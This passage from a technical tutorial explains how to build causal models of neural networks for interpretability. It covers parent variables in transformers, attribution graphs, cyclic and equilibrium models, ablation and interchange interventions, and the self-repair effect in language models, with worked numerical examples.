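- W2 = (1, 1, 1), so xW2 = i + j + k
- W3 = (0, 0, 1), so xW3 = k

The output weights are (0, 1, 0), so the output is 0·xW1 + 1·xW2 + 0·xW3. Only xW2 is a parent of the output, because the other two hidden values have weight 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Overwriting the first hidden value with 100 leaves the output at 6. A probe on the first hidden value would still recover i + j perfectly, and a probe on the third would recover k, so someone who ran these probes might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

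Changing the output weights to (1, 0, 1) makes the output xW1 + xW3, which is again i + j + k. This second network really does add the first two numbers and then the third. For any given input, the two networks have the same hidden values and output, so we can't tell them apart from records of forward passes. We have to look at the weights or intervene.

In a trained network, the same information may be available in many places. The appendix of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes probes on BERT, a transformer trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At almost every position, the probes could identify with nearly perfect accuracy how matching nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the two sentences were related. That result cannot show which of those positions the later layers depend on.

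Scores for how much a unit contributes to the output depend on the weights after it, but they do not identify its parents. In the same appendix's example, a network adds four numbers, using one hidden unit for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), each hidden unit equals 7 and contributes 7 to the output of 14. Integrated gradients, a leading attribution method, gives both units a score of 7, although they have no parent in common.

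### Parents in a transformer

At each token position, a transformer layer adds the results of its attention heads and its MLP to the residual stream. Write z_t^l for the stream at position t after layer l, a_t^l for the attention result and m_t^l for the MLP result. McGrath and colleagues give the equation

z_t^l = z_t^(l−1) + a_t^l + m_t^l

and the following mechanisms for the other terms, where L is the last layer:

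| Variable | Computed from | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| a_t^l | attention over positions 1 to t | z_1^(l−1), …, z_t^(l−1) |
| m_t^l | MLP at position t | z_t^(l−1) |
| z_t^l | the sum above | z_t^(l−1), a_t^l, m_t^l |
| logits at t | the final stream, rescaled and multiplied by a matrix | z_t^L |

The entry for the MLP follows their equations but conflicts with a later part of their paper. When they add up how the network responds to disabling an attention layer, they include the MLP of the same layer, because in their model the MLP comes after attention. The MLP's input is then z_t^(l−1) + a_t^l, which makes a_t^l a second parent of m_t^l. Some transformers include the same layer's attention output in the MLP's input, and others don't. Without an arrow from a_t^l to m_t^l, disabling attention in a layer could not affect that layer's MLP.

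Whether the stream itself should be a variable is a separate choice. Substituting the sum for one layer into the sum for the next, all the way up, gives

z_t^L = z_t^0 + a_t^1 + m_t^1 + … + a_t^L + m_t^L

McGrath and colleagues studied a network with 32 layers, so this sum has 65 terms. If the causal model includes the stream after every layer as a variable, the final stream has three parents. If it leaves out the intermediate streams, the final stream has 65 parents, including every attention and MLP result at that position. McGrath and colleagues rely on the second causal model when they measure a layer's direct effect on the logits, which is the effect of changing that layer's result while holding the results of all other layers fixed. In the first, holding the later streams fixed as well would block the change completely. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on which variables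 the modeller includes, as it did when the modeller left the flame out of the grill.

a_t^l depends only on positions 1 to t because the causal mask stops each position from using later ones. The mask is named for the order of the text and has no special connection with causal models, but it does remove arrows. Attention over n positions would have n² arrows from the streams to the attention results without the mask, but has n(n + 1)/2 with it. For a text of six tokens, the mask removes 15 of the 36 arrows, and an intervention at the fifth token cannot affect the first four.

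BERT has no such mask, so the appendix of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* models it as a grid in which every cell has the whole previous row as its parents. The appendix uses the same grid for an LSTM, an older kind of network that passes a running state from one word to the next, here in both directions. The LSTM's compute graph, unlike BERT's, has connections within a row. Substitution removes these from the causal model, as it removed the intermediate streams. As a result, the grid gives correct predictions for the LSTM only if an experimenter overwrites a cell after the network has computed the whole row.

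An attention result has the same parents for every input, but how much each parent affects it depends on the input. An attention head computes a score for each position it can use, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of values from those positions. Suppose a head can use two positions, with values v1 and v2. If their scores are equal, both weights are 0.5, and raising v2 by 1 raises the result by 0.5. If the first score is higher by 5, the weights are about 0.993 and 0.007, and the same change in v2 raises the result by about 0.007. The scores depend on the contents of the stream, so different texts produce different weights.

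A finite score never produces a weight of exactly zero, so v2 remains a parent in both cases. The mask makes the weight zero on every input, so it removes the arrow. Influence also depends on what happens elsewhere in the network. McGrath and colleagues found that disabling one attention layer can make a later one contribute more.

### Graphs for single inputs

A fixed graph includes an arrow if the parent makes a difference to the child in at least one setting, so it shows every dependence that could matter on any input. The nine-arrow graph of the max network, for example, does not show that Y1 and Y2 are never active together. The problem is much worse in a language model, where almost everything in one layer is connected to almost everything in the next.

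Recently, researchers have instead drawn a separate graph for each input. The most common kind is the attribution graph, which Lindsey and others introduced in 2025. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers first replace each MLP with a transcoder, a model trained to imitate the MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then run one prompt and freeze every ReLU, attention weight and rescaling factor at its value on that prompt. The remaining calculation is linear, so the contributions to each feature add up. The nodes of the graph are the tokens, the active features and the logits, and the researchers delete arrows with very small contributions. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines the number on an arrow as the source's activation multiplied by the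 source's linear influence on the target.

The max network is small enough to do this by hand. On the input (5, 3), Y2 is inactive and drops out. X1 contributes 5 to Y1 and X2 contributes −3, for a total of 2. They contribute 5 and 3 to Y3, for a total of 8. Y1 then contributes 1 to the output and Y3 contributes 4, for a total of 5. This graph has six arrows. The graph for the input (3, 5) also has six arrows, but with Y2 in place of Y1. Comparing the two graphs shows that the network uses a different unit depending on which input is larger, which the fixed graph does not show.

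The numbers in such a graph hold only for changes that would leave the frozen parts as they were. Suppose we keep the graph for (5, 3) and lower X1 to 1. With its ReLU frozen in the active state, Y1 becomes −2, Y3 becomes 4, and the predicted output is ½(−2 + 4) = 1, but the network returns 3. In a transformer, freezing the attention weights also means that the graph shows what a head copied from each position but not why that position got so much weight. The transcoders also imitate the MLPs imperfectly. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to image-generating diffusion models, includes extra nodes for the part of each MLP's result that the transcoder fails to reproduce, and the graph explains less when those nodes are larger.

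Because every input has its own graph, there are a great many to sort through, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an attempt to do this automatically. The researchers made graphs for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia and had the language model GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. They reviewed the ten highest-rated graphs by hand and present two. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many features related to rivers were active, although the passage does not mention water, and when allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers take this as a sign of planning. That is a reasonable guess, but "Fork" in a place name usually refers to a river anyway, so the features might only reflect the word the model was about to produce.

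Bleher draws one graph for each set of similar inputs. In a hand-built network that sorts points in the plane into four quadrants, he suppressed groups of hidden neurons and recorded which other neurons changed. Each quadrant produced a graph with ten arrows, and the four graphs had no arrows in common, although the network did not change. Bleher suppresses neurons by moving the input, which keeps the network in states it can reach but also changes neurons in earlier layers. Some arrows therefore run backwards, from the second hidden layer to the first, so an arrow does not mean that one neuron is a parent of the other. Untrained random networks gave graphs about as large as those of trained ones, so the size of a graph is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

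To explain a whole task, a researcher has to recombine the single-input graphs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) first selects the highest-scoring components for each input, with cutoffs ranging from the top 1 per cent to the top 30 per cent. The task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least a chosen share of the inputs. This works well if the network does the same thing every time. But suppose we apply the rule to the active units of the max network, with a required share of 60 per cent and test pairs in which each input is the larger one half of the time. Y1 and Y2 are each active on only half of the pairs, so the rule keeps only Y3. If we then set Y1 and Y2 to zero, the network returns the midpoint of its inputs instead of the larger one.

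## Checking for loops and computing the values

Once a modeller knows every variable's parents, the next step is to check that the model is acyclic, meaning that no chain of parents leads from a variable back to itself. The check must cover whole chains because two variables can be each other's parents even if neither is its own parent. Geiger and colleagues define an acyclic model as one whose parent relation is "irreflexive", which literally means only that no variable is its own parent. But they later call a two-variable loop cyclic, so they evidently mean to exclude longer loops too.

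A feed-forward network passes the check because we can number its layers from the inputs upwards. Every arrow then runs from a lower number to a higher one, so no chain of arrows can return to its start. In a transformer, we also have to number the steps inside each layer, since the MLP may use the attention output from the same layer. We can check the wiring instead of the parents, because every parent is connected to its child in the wiring.

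### One solution for every input

A solution is a setting of all the variables that satisfies every mechanism at once. A finite acyclic model has exactly one, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Some variable has no parents. To find one, start at any variable, move to one of its parents, then to a parent of that one, and so on. No variable can come up twice, since that would be a loop. The model has finitely many variables, so the walk must end.
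2. Put this variable first in a list and delete it from the graph. The rest of the graph still has no loops, so we can repeat step 1 until the list contains every variable. Each variable then comes after all its parents.
3. Go down the list and give each variable the value that its mechanism returns. The result satisfies every mechanism, so there is at least one solution. Any other solution would have to agree with it on the first variable, whose mechanism is a constant, then on the second, and so on to the end. There is therefore only one.

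An input only replaces some of the model's constants with others, so the proof covers every input. The proof works only if every variable has finitely many ancestors, as in any finite model. Suppose that X1 = X2 + 1, X2 = X3 + 1 and so on without end, and that every value is a positive whole number. This model has no loop, but it also has no solution, because positive whole numbers can't keep falling by one forever.

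The third step of the proof is the forward pass. For the input (5, 3), the max network computes:

| Order | Mechanism | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X1 | 5 |
| 2 | X2 | 3 |
| 3 | Y1 = ReLU(5 − 3) | 2 |
| 4 | Y2 = ReLU(3 − 5) | 0 |
| 5 | Y3 = ReLU(5 + 3) | 8 |
| 6 | Z = ½(2 + 0 + 8) | 5 |

The two inputs can come in either order and the three hidden units in any order, so there are 2 × 6 = 12 valid orders, and they all give the same result. A computer can also calculate a whole layer at once, because the units in a layer don't depend on each other.

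### What a loop does to the solutions

Geiger and colleagues give an example with two variables. X is a whole number from 0 to 9, and Y is either true or false. The mechanism of X returns 6 if Y is true and 0 otherwise. The number of solutions depends on the mechanism of Y:

| Mechanism of Y | Suppose Y is true | Suppose Y is false | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| true if X ≤ 5 | X is 6, so Y should be false | X is 0, so Y should be true | none |
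| true if X > 5 | X is 6, so Y should be true | X is 0, so Y should be false | two |

Neither variable can be computed before the other. The first model makes no prediction, and the second does not determine which of its two solutions will occur.

Geiger and colleagues create both loops by rewriting the mechanisms of an acyclic model. Fixing variables at constant values only removes arrows, so it cannot create a loop. The model of a feed-forward network therefore still has exactly one solution, no matter how many units an experimenter fixes this way.

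Models with loops do not have this security. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example that, without its random disturbances, has these equations:

- X1 = X2
- X2 = X1 + X3
- X3 = −X1

The first two equations force X3 to be 0, so the only solution sets all three variables to 0. Fixing X3 at 1 turns the other equations into X1 = X2 and X2 = X1 + 1, which contradict each other. Fixing X2 at 1 as well restores a solution, in which all three variables are 1.

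### Recurrent networks and shared weights

Some networks reuse their own results, and whether they count as feed-forward depends on how the modeller describes them. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. If we feed the max network's output back in as its first input, it becomes recurrent and keeps a running maximum. For the numbers 5, 3 and 7, the running maximum is 5 after the second number and 7 after the third.

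With a single variable for the running maximum, the equation is Z = max(Z, X). Z is then its own parent, and if X is 3, every value of Z from 3 upwards is a solution. The equation does not distinguish the old maximum from the new one. Adding a time index solves this problem:

Z_t = max(Z_(t−1), X_t), starting from Z_1 = X_1

Unrolling a loop means replacing it with a separate copy of the variables for each time step, so the inputs and the three hidden units need the same time index. Every arrow in the unrolled model stays within a time step or runs forward to the next, so there are no loops. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore extend their result about feed-forward networks to unrolled recurrent networks.

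The drawback is that the model grows with the length of the sequence. The model for two numbers has 6 variables and 9 arrows, and each further number adds 5 variables and 9 arrows, so the running maximum of 100 numbers needs 496 variables and 891 arrows. A sequence of a different length needs a different model. Substituting away the hidden variables makes the model smaller, but then the parents of each output are all the inputs up to and including that step.

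All the copies in the unrolled model use the same nine weights. This does not create a loop, because the weights are constants, and two mechanisms can contain the same constant without either variable depending on the other. The weights therefore need no time index. If the modeller made a weight a variable, one variable with arrows into every copy would be enough, and the model would still be acyclic. Editing a shared weight in the program changes the mechanism at every time step, but in the causal model the modeller can replace the mechanism at a single step.

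Networks can also share weights without being recurrent. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same weights to every patch of an image and needs no unrolling. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) points out that a network with the same weights in every layer can represent any deep network of equal depth with only a linear increase in width. We can therefore infer little about what a network computes from shared weights alone.

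### When a language model reads its own output

A language model produces one token in each forward pass, which is added to the input for the next pass. All the tokens in the text are input variables in a causal model of a single pass, but only the prompt tokens are input variables in a model of the whole process, because each generated token depends on the tokens before it. The modeller has to index the tokens by position, so that token t + 1 is a function of tokens 1 to t. If the program chooses tokens at random, each step also needs an input variable for the random draw.

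Unrolling usually requires only one set of variables per position, rather than a complete copy of the network for every pass, because the causal mask keeps the internal values at earlier positions the same when the text grows. In the 32-layer network that McGrath and colleagues studied, giving every layer variables for the attention result, the MLP result and the residual stream adds 96 vectors per token, or about 48,000 for a 500-token answer. The modeller needs separate copies for each pass only if an experimenter overwrites a value in one pass and not in the others.

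Feeding outputs back also changes what it means to measure an input's effect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that the inputs of such a network cause one another. If someone changes an early word of a prompt, the model may write a different next word, which affects everything after it. An experimenter can let this happen or hold the later words fixed, and the results can differ.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues calculate the averages and covariances of a feed-forward network's inputs once, from the training data, and use them for every intervention. This shortcut also works for a recurrent network whose outputs do not return as inputs. If the outputs become later inputs, an intervention changes those inputs, so the researchers have to run the network again on all n training sequences for every value they test, which increases the computation for each input by a factor of n.

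They tried this with a recurrent network trained on NASA flight data, which used its prediction for each moment as its input for the next. One aircraft had landed on a slippery runway, where the pilot could not brake in time. To find what influenced its sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown, they set an earlier input to a chosen value and simulated what followed for every flight in the training data. Acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seven seconds had strong effects. To limit the computation, the method uses only the inputs on which the output still depends strongly, which here meant going back about 20 seconds.

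### Networks defined by an equilibrium

The hardest case is a network whose hidden state is the solution of an equation. According to *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), a deep equilibrium model replaces a stack of layers with one function f, which it applies to its own output. For an input u, the hidden state is a value z* that f leaves unchanged:

z* = f(z*, u)

A separate function then computes the answer from z*. *Deep Equilibrium Models*, which introduced the design, reports that some networks with the same weights in every layer tend towards such a fixed point as they get deeper.

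Suppose the state is a single number and f(z, u) = ½z + u. For u = 3, the fixed point is 6. Applying f repeatedly from 0 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, and each step halves the distance to 6. This f is a contraction, meaning it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. Applying a contraction repeatedly leads to the same fixed point from any starting state.

To unroll this network, we index the state by iteration instead of by time step, so that z_k = f(z_(k−1), u). If f has L layers, K iterations are equivalent to a feed-forward network with K × L layers and shared weights. The unrolled model is acyclic but approximate, since its state after four iterations is 5.625 instead of 6. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy depends on how strongly f contracts and on the input.

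Training an unrolled network by the usual method also takes memory proportional to K, because the computer stores the result of every iteration. Equilibrium models avoid this by calculating how the fixed point changes with the weights directly from the equation. The program may also find z* with a different solver, in which case the computer never calculates the unrolled model's intermediate states.

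Interventions also have different effects in the two descriptions. In the model with the loop, setting z to 100 makes it 100. In the unrolled model, setting only z_2 to 100 makes the next states 53 and 29.5, and the sequence then moves back towards 6. To hold one unit of a larger state fixed while the others settle, an experimenter has to overwrite that unit at every iteration.

### Loops that appear when a model is simplified

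A model without loops can acquire them when a modeller merges several of its variables into one. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with bubble sort, a method for putting a list in order. Each pass goes through the list from left to right, compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if the left one is larger. The passes continue until nothing changes. For the list 3, 2, 1, the results are:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
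|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After pass 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Their causal model has a variable for each position after each pass, and variables for the comparisons and the number being carried along the list. It has infinitely many variables so that it can handle lists of any length and any number of passes. But every variable has finitely many ancestors, all in earlier passes or earlier in the same pass, so the model is acyclic and still has exactly one solution for each list.

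Geiger and colleagues first remove the comparisons and the carried numbers, which leaves one row of variables for each pass and creates no loops. They then merge each column below the starting row into a single variable, whose value is the complete history of that position. In the example, the history of position 1 begins 2, 1, 1 and that of position 2 begins 1, 2, 2. The value at each position after the second pass depends on the value at the other position after the first, so the two histories depend on each other and the merged model has a loop.

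Merging variables can also create a loop in a feed-forward network. In the unrolled running maximum, Z_2 feeds the three hidden units of the next step, and those units feed Z_3. If a modeller merges Z_2 and Z_3, the merged variable is both a parent and a child of the hidden units between them. Merging units within a single layer never creates a loop, and neither does merging units from different layers if the resulting groups can be ordered so that no arrow runs backwards.

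These loops are fairly harmless, because merging only relabels the settings. Every solution of the merged model corresponds to a solution of the original, so the merged model still has exactly one solution. This remains true if an experimenter fixes some merged variables, since fixing a merged variable is the same as fixing all its members in the original model.

Discarding part of the merged values can leave the equations with more than one solution. In the last step, Geiger and colleagues keep only the number on which each history settles. Their mechanisms avoid the problem by computing the sorted list directly from the unsorted one, so each input has a single solution. If the equations instead required only that another pass leave the list unchanged, every sorted list would be a solution, whatever the input.

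### When a model with loops has a solution

Loops in models of the world often have a similar origin. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a market, in which prices depend on the quantities supplied and demanded, and those quantities depend on prices. The underlying process has no loops because each change takes time. Loops appear when a modeller describes only the equilibrium or approximates the process over time.

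Their theory describes when the equations of such a model have a solution. A model is uniquely solvable with respect to a group of its variables if the equations for that group have exactly one solution whatever values the other variables take, except under outside conditions that have probability zero. A model is "simple" if this holds for every group. Every acyclic model is simple, and so are some models with loops. A simple model still has exactly one solution when someone fixes any of its variables. The earlier example with X1, X2 and X3 has one solution as a whole, but it is not simple because the equations for X1 and X2 have no solution when X3 is 1.

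A linear model can be written as x = Bx + e, where the matrix B holds the coefficients between the variables and e holds everything from outside. Bongers and colleagues showed in 2016 that this has exactly one solution if and only if the matrix I − B is invertible, where I is the identity matrix. For the single equation z = bz + u, this means that b must not equal 1. When b = 2 and u = 3, the only solution is −3, but repeated calculation from 0 gives 3, 9, 21 and ever larger numbers. Running the network step by step may therefore fail to find a solution even when exactly one exists.

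Equilibrium networks are generally nonlinear, and *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) notes that they may have no fixed point or more than one. Some designs guarantee exactly one by restricting f, for instance by making it a contraction. If f is a contraction under ordinary Euclidean distance, it remains one when an experimenter holds some units fixed, so the other units still settle on a single state. If a guarantee covers only the undisturbed network, the other units may not do so.

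Whether an equilibrium network has a loop depends partly on the definition of a parent. Under Geiger and colleagues' test, z is its own parent in z = ½z + u, because changing z changes the value of ½z + u. Bongers and colleagues count a variable as its own parent only if its equation fails to determine it uniquely from the other variables. This equation has the unique solution z = 2u, so they would draw no arrow from z to itself. By their definition, a network is acyclic if a single variable represents its whole state and each input has exactly one equilibrium. If each unit has its own variable instead, the graph generally has loops between units.

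## Intervening on the network

The equations of an acyclic model have exactly one solution for each input, even after an experimenter fixes some of the variables. The experimenter can therefore predict the outcome of such an intervention from the equations or carry it out on the network itself. It is harder to decide what the outcome implies about the network when nobody intervenes, and the answer depends partly on the kind of intervention.

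### Three kinds of intervention

A hard intervention fixes variables at constant values. A partial setting i, such as Y1 = 0, specifies these values, and M_i is the model M after the change. A soft intervention replaces a mechanism with another function, which may still depend on other variables. For example, replacing Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) with Y1 = X1 removes the arrow from X2 to Y1 and keeps the one from X1. Hard interventions are the special case in which the new function is a constant.

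Geiger and colleagues add a more general kind of intervention, which they call an interventional. It is a rule that takes the old mechanism and returns a new one, such as "add 1 to whatever the mechanism returns". Applying this rule to Y1 once gives the same result as the soft intervention Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) + 1. Repeating the soft intervention has no further effect, but applying the rule twice adds 2. In one of their examples, Y is true if X is greater than 5, and the rule negates Y's mechanism, so applying it a second time restores the original model.

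The usual experimental techniques fit this scheme. Several are forms of ablation, which disables part of a network by overwriting its value. The table shows each technique applied to Y1 while the max network runs on the input (5, 3). Without intervention, Y1 is 2 and the output is 5.

| Technique | What replaces the normal value | Kind | Y1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | hard | 0 | 4 |
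| Mean ablation | the average over some inputs, here (5, 3) and (3, 5) | hard | 1 | 4.5 |
| Resample ablation | the value on a randomly drawn input, here (9, 2) | hard | 7 | 7.5 |
| Activation patching | the value on a chosen input, here (2, 6) | hard | 0 | 4 |
| Replacement by a formula | a function of other variables, here X1 | soft | 5 | 6.5 |
| Steering | the normal value plus a constant, here 1 | rule | 3 | 5.5 |

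Authors use these names inconsistently. Some call almost any overwriting of internal values "activation patching", while Geiger and colleagues propose limiting the term to copying values from another run.

Steering can show that a network can be controlled without showing how it works. Take the unit Y5 = ReLU(−X1 − 1), which is 0 for every positive input, and suppose it feeds the output with a weight of ½. Steering Y5 up by 10 raises the output by 5, although the unit plays no part in finding the larger number. Copying its value from another input would change nothing, because that value is also 0. More generally, Geiger and colleagues warn that a successful analysis with copied values implies some control over the network, but the reverse does not hold.

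### Interchange interventions

The formal name for copying values from another run is an interchange intervention. It needs a base input b, a source input s and a set X of variables that are not inputs. First, run the model on the source and keep the values of X:

i = Proj_X(Solve(M_s))

Solve(M_s) is the solution of the model on the source, and Proj_X picks out the part of it that concerns X. Then run the model on the base with X fixed at these values. An experimenter can also use several sources s1, …, sk at once, with a separate set of variables for each. The sets must not overlap, and the intervention combines all the copied values:

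IntInv(M, ⟨s1, …, sk⟩, ⟨X1, …, Xk⟩) = Proj_X1(Solve(M_s1)) ∪ … ∪ Proj_Xk(Solve(M_sk))

The result is a hard intervention whose constants come from other runs. Researchers use it to test whether a smaller model matches a network, and the share of such tests on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. For the max network with base (5, 3) and source (2, 6), there are three ways to copy a single hidden unit:

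| Run | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 3) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Source (2, 6) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Base with Y1 from the source | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Base with Y2 from the source | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Base with Y3 from the source | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

Researchers often turn such results into a patch score, the share of the gap between the two outputs that the copied value closes. The gap here is 1, so the scores are −1 for Y1, 2 for Y2 and 0 for Y3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a patch may overshoot or push the output in the opposite direction. The three scores add up to 1 only because the max network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units. In deeper networks, the effect of one patch can depend on another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues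 that patching estimates contain such interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and the copied values.

### A counterfactual is a second run

"Had Y1 been 0 on this input, the output would have been 4" is a counterfactual about one particular run. Pearl evaluates such statements in three steps, which Bleher summarises as abduction (inferring the unobserved factors from what happened), action (changing the chosen variable) and prediction (computing the consequences). Suppose Y = X + U, where U is unobserved. If X was 1 and Y was 3, U must have been 2, so Y would have been 4 had X been 2. With more complicated equations, many values of U may fit the observation, and the counterfactual may then have no definite answer.

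A feed-forward network has no unobserved factors. Its only outside values are the inputs, which the experimenter already has, so abduction amounts to supplying the same input again. Action means overwriting a value, and prediction means running the rest of the forward pass. If a program uses random numbers, as a chatbot does when it draws its next token at random, the experimenter also has to record those numbers and reuse them in the second run. McGrath and colleagues treat networks with built-in noise, such as diffusion models, similarly, by adding an outside variable for each source of noise.

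### States that no input produces

Of the two patches that changed the output of the max network, only one gave a hidden layer that an input could produce. Copying Y1 gave (0, 0, 8), which is also the hidden layer for the input (4, 4), so the output had to be 4. Copying Y2 made Y1 equal to 2 and Y2 equal to 4, which no input can do, because X1 would have to exceed X2 by 2 while X2 exceeded X1 by 4. The output was 7, which is larger than any number in the two inputs, even though the copied value came from a real run.

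For positive inputs, the reachable hidden layers are those in which at least one of Y1 and Y2 is 0 and the other is smaller than Y3. Ablations can easily break these conditions. Setting Y3 to zero on the input (5, 3) gives (2, 0, 0), which is unreachable because Y1 is larger than Y3. The mean ablation in the first table gives a reachable state on (5, 3), but on (3, 5) it gives (1, 2, 8), which is unreachable because neither Y1 nor Y2 is 0.

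The same thing happens in trained networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports that a wide range of intervention methods often push a network's internal values away from their normal ones. Some of these departures are harmless, such as an unusual value in a unit whose outgoing weight is zero. The paper calls others pernicious because they activate a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs leave dormant. The network may even produce the output that the researcher's hypothesis predicted, so the experiment appears to confirm the hypothesis.

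A dormant pathway has no effect on a network's output until someone intervenes. For example, the max network can be given an extra unit, W = ReLU(Y1 + Y2 − Y3), whose value is added to the output. The distance between two positive numbers is always less than their sum, so W is 0 on every permitted input and the network still returns the larger number. Copying Y1 = 19 from the source (20, 1) into the run on (5, 3) raises W to 11 and the output to 24.5, whereas the original network would give 13.5 under the same intervention.

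Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* recounts that Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of a layer can succeed through a dormant parallel pathway, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is. The paper aims to study the question more rigorously by establishing which interventions are pernicious in cases where the answer is known, then scoring detection methods against those cases. It also notes that a training method proposed by Grant and colleagues shrinks the departures as a whole without targeting the pernicious ones.

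One practical response is to check each patch. The library *reward-lens* (2026) records the mean and spread of each component's normal values and flags a patched value more than two standard deviations from the mean. It then classifies a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the outputs, and as harmless otherwise. Because the library checks one component at a time, it could fail to flag Y2 = 4, which is an ordinary value for Y2 but impossible when Y1 = 2. It also cannot distinguish a large spurious effect from a large real one, because it classifies flagged patches by effect size.

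Bleher changes the input instead of overwriting a neuron, to avoid unreachable states, which he thinks distort the coordination between neurons. But there may be many ways to change the input, and they can give different outputs. To bring Y1 to 0 from (5, 3), one could lower X1 to 3, raise X2 to 5, or move both to 4, which gives outputs of 3, 5 and 4 respectively. The hard intervention Y1 = 0 gives only one output on this input, 4. Bleher describes his method as an implementation of Pearl's three steps, but Pearl's action step overrides a variable without changing its causes.

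Unreachable states can also be useful, since one of them showed that an explanation of the "and" network described earlier was wrong. Whether such a test is fair depends on the claim being tested. The output of 7 is good evidence that the output unit adds half of Y2, because that claim concerns one mechanism and covers every setting, but it is poor evidence about what the network does with pairs of numbers, since no pair leads to that state. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining several kinds of evidence: that patching restores a behaviour, that ablation destroys it, that a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and that the effects carry over to new examples.

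### Total, direct and indirect effects

An intervention can affect the output by several routes, and there are three standard ways to measure its effect. Suppose a component C has the value c on some input, and an experimenter changes it to c′. Let R be the remaining variables between the input and the output, with values r before the change and r′ after it.

| Effect | Change in the output when |
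|---|---|
| Total | C becomes c′ and R responds |
| Direct | C becomes c′ and R stays at r |
| Indirect | C stays at c and R becomes r′ |

In the max network, each hidden unit affects the output only directly, and each input affects it only indirectly. McGrath and colleagues point out that in a language model, only components at the last token position can affect the next-token logits directly. Effects from earlier positions have to pass through at least one attention head.

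Geiger and colleagues use interchange interventions to define how much of an input's effect passes through a particular unit, called a mediator. When the input of the max network changes from (5, 3) to (9, 3), the output rises from 5 to 9. If Y1 keeps its old value of 2 on the new input, the output is 7 instead of 9, so the indirect effect through Y1 is 2. If Y1 takes its new value of 6 on the old input, the output is also 7, which leaves a direct effect of 2 through the routes that avoid Y1. The two effects add up to the total of 4.

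The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose H = X and the output is X · H. Changing X from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 4, a total effect of 3. By the definitions of Geiger and colleagues, the direct effect is 4 − 1·2 = 2 and the indirect effect through H is 4 − 2·1 = 2. Their sum is 4 because each includes the extra gain from raising both factors together. If we instead measure each change from the original state, both effects are 1 and their sum is only 2.

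Path patching isolates a route more precisely by changing what one variable passes to another while keeping the other connections at their old values. This requires nested interchange interventions, because the receiving variable must be set to the value it would have if only that connection had changed.

### Self-repair

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues disabled individual layers of a language model and found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the damage could spread to later layers. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". To disable a layer, they replaced its result at the last position with its result on a different prompt. They repeated this with 15 replacement prompts and measured the logit of the answer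 that the intact model preferred.

Later layers were making up for part of the loss. In their examples, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Researchers who had seen similar backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that they came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. But DeepMind had trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

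*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributes part of self-repair to the way a transformer rescales the final residual stream according to its size before computing the logits. Removing a contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. Suppose that the stream is (16, 12), an attention head supplies 7 of the 16, and the logit is the first number divided by the length of the stream. The logit is 16/20 = 0.8. Without the head, the stream is (9, 12), whose length is 15, so the logit is 9/15 = 0.6. If the divisor had stayed at 20, the logit would have been 0.45. The rescaling therefore reduces the drop in the logit from 0.35 to 0.2, or by about 43 per cent, even though no other component has changed its contribution.

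Rushing and Nanda measured this in several models, on the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects. Rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The figure is rough because self-repair varies so much between tokens that they had to clip each percentage to between 0 and 100.

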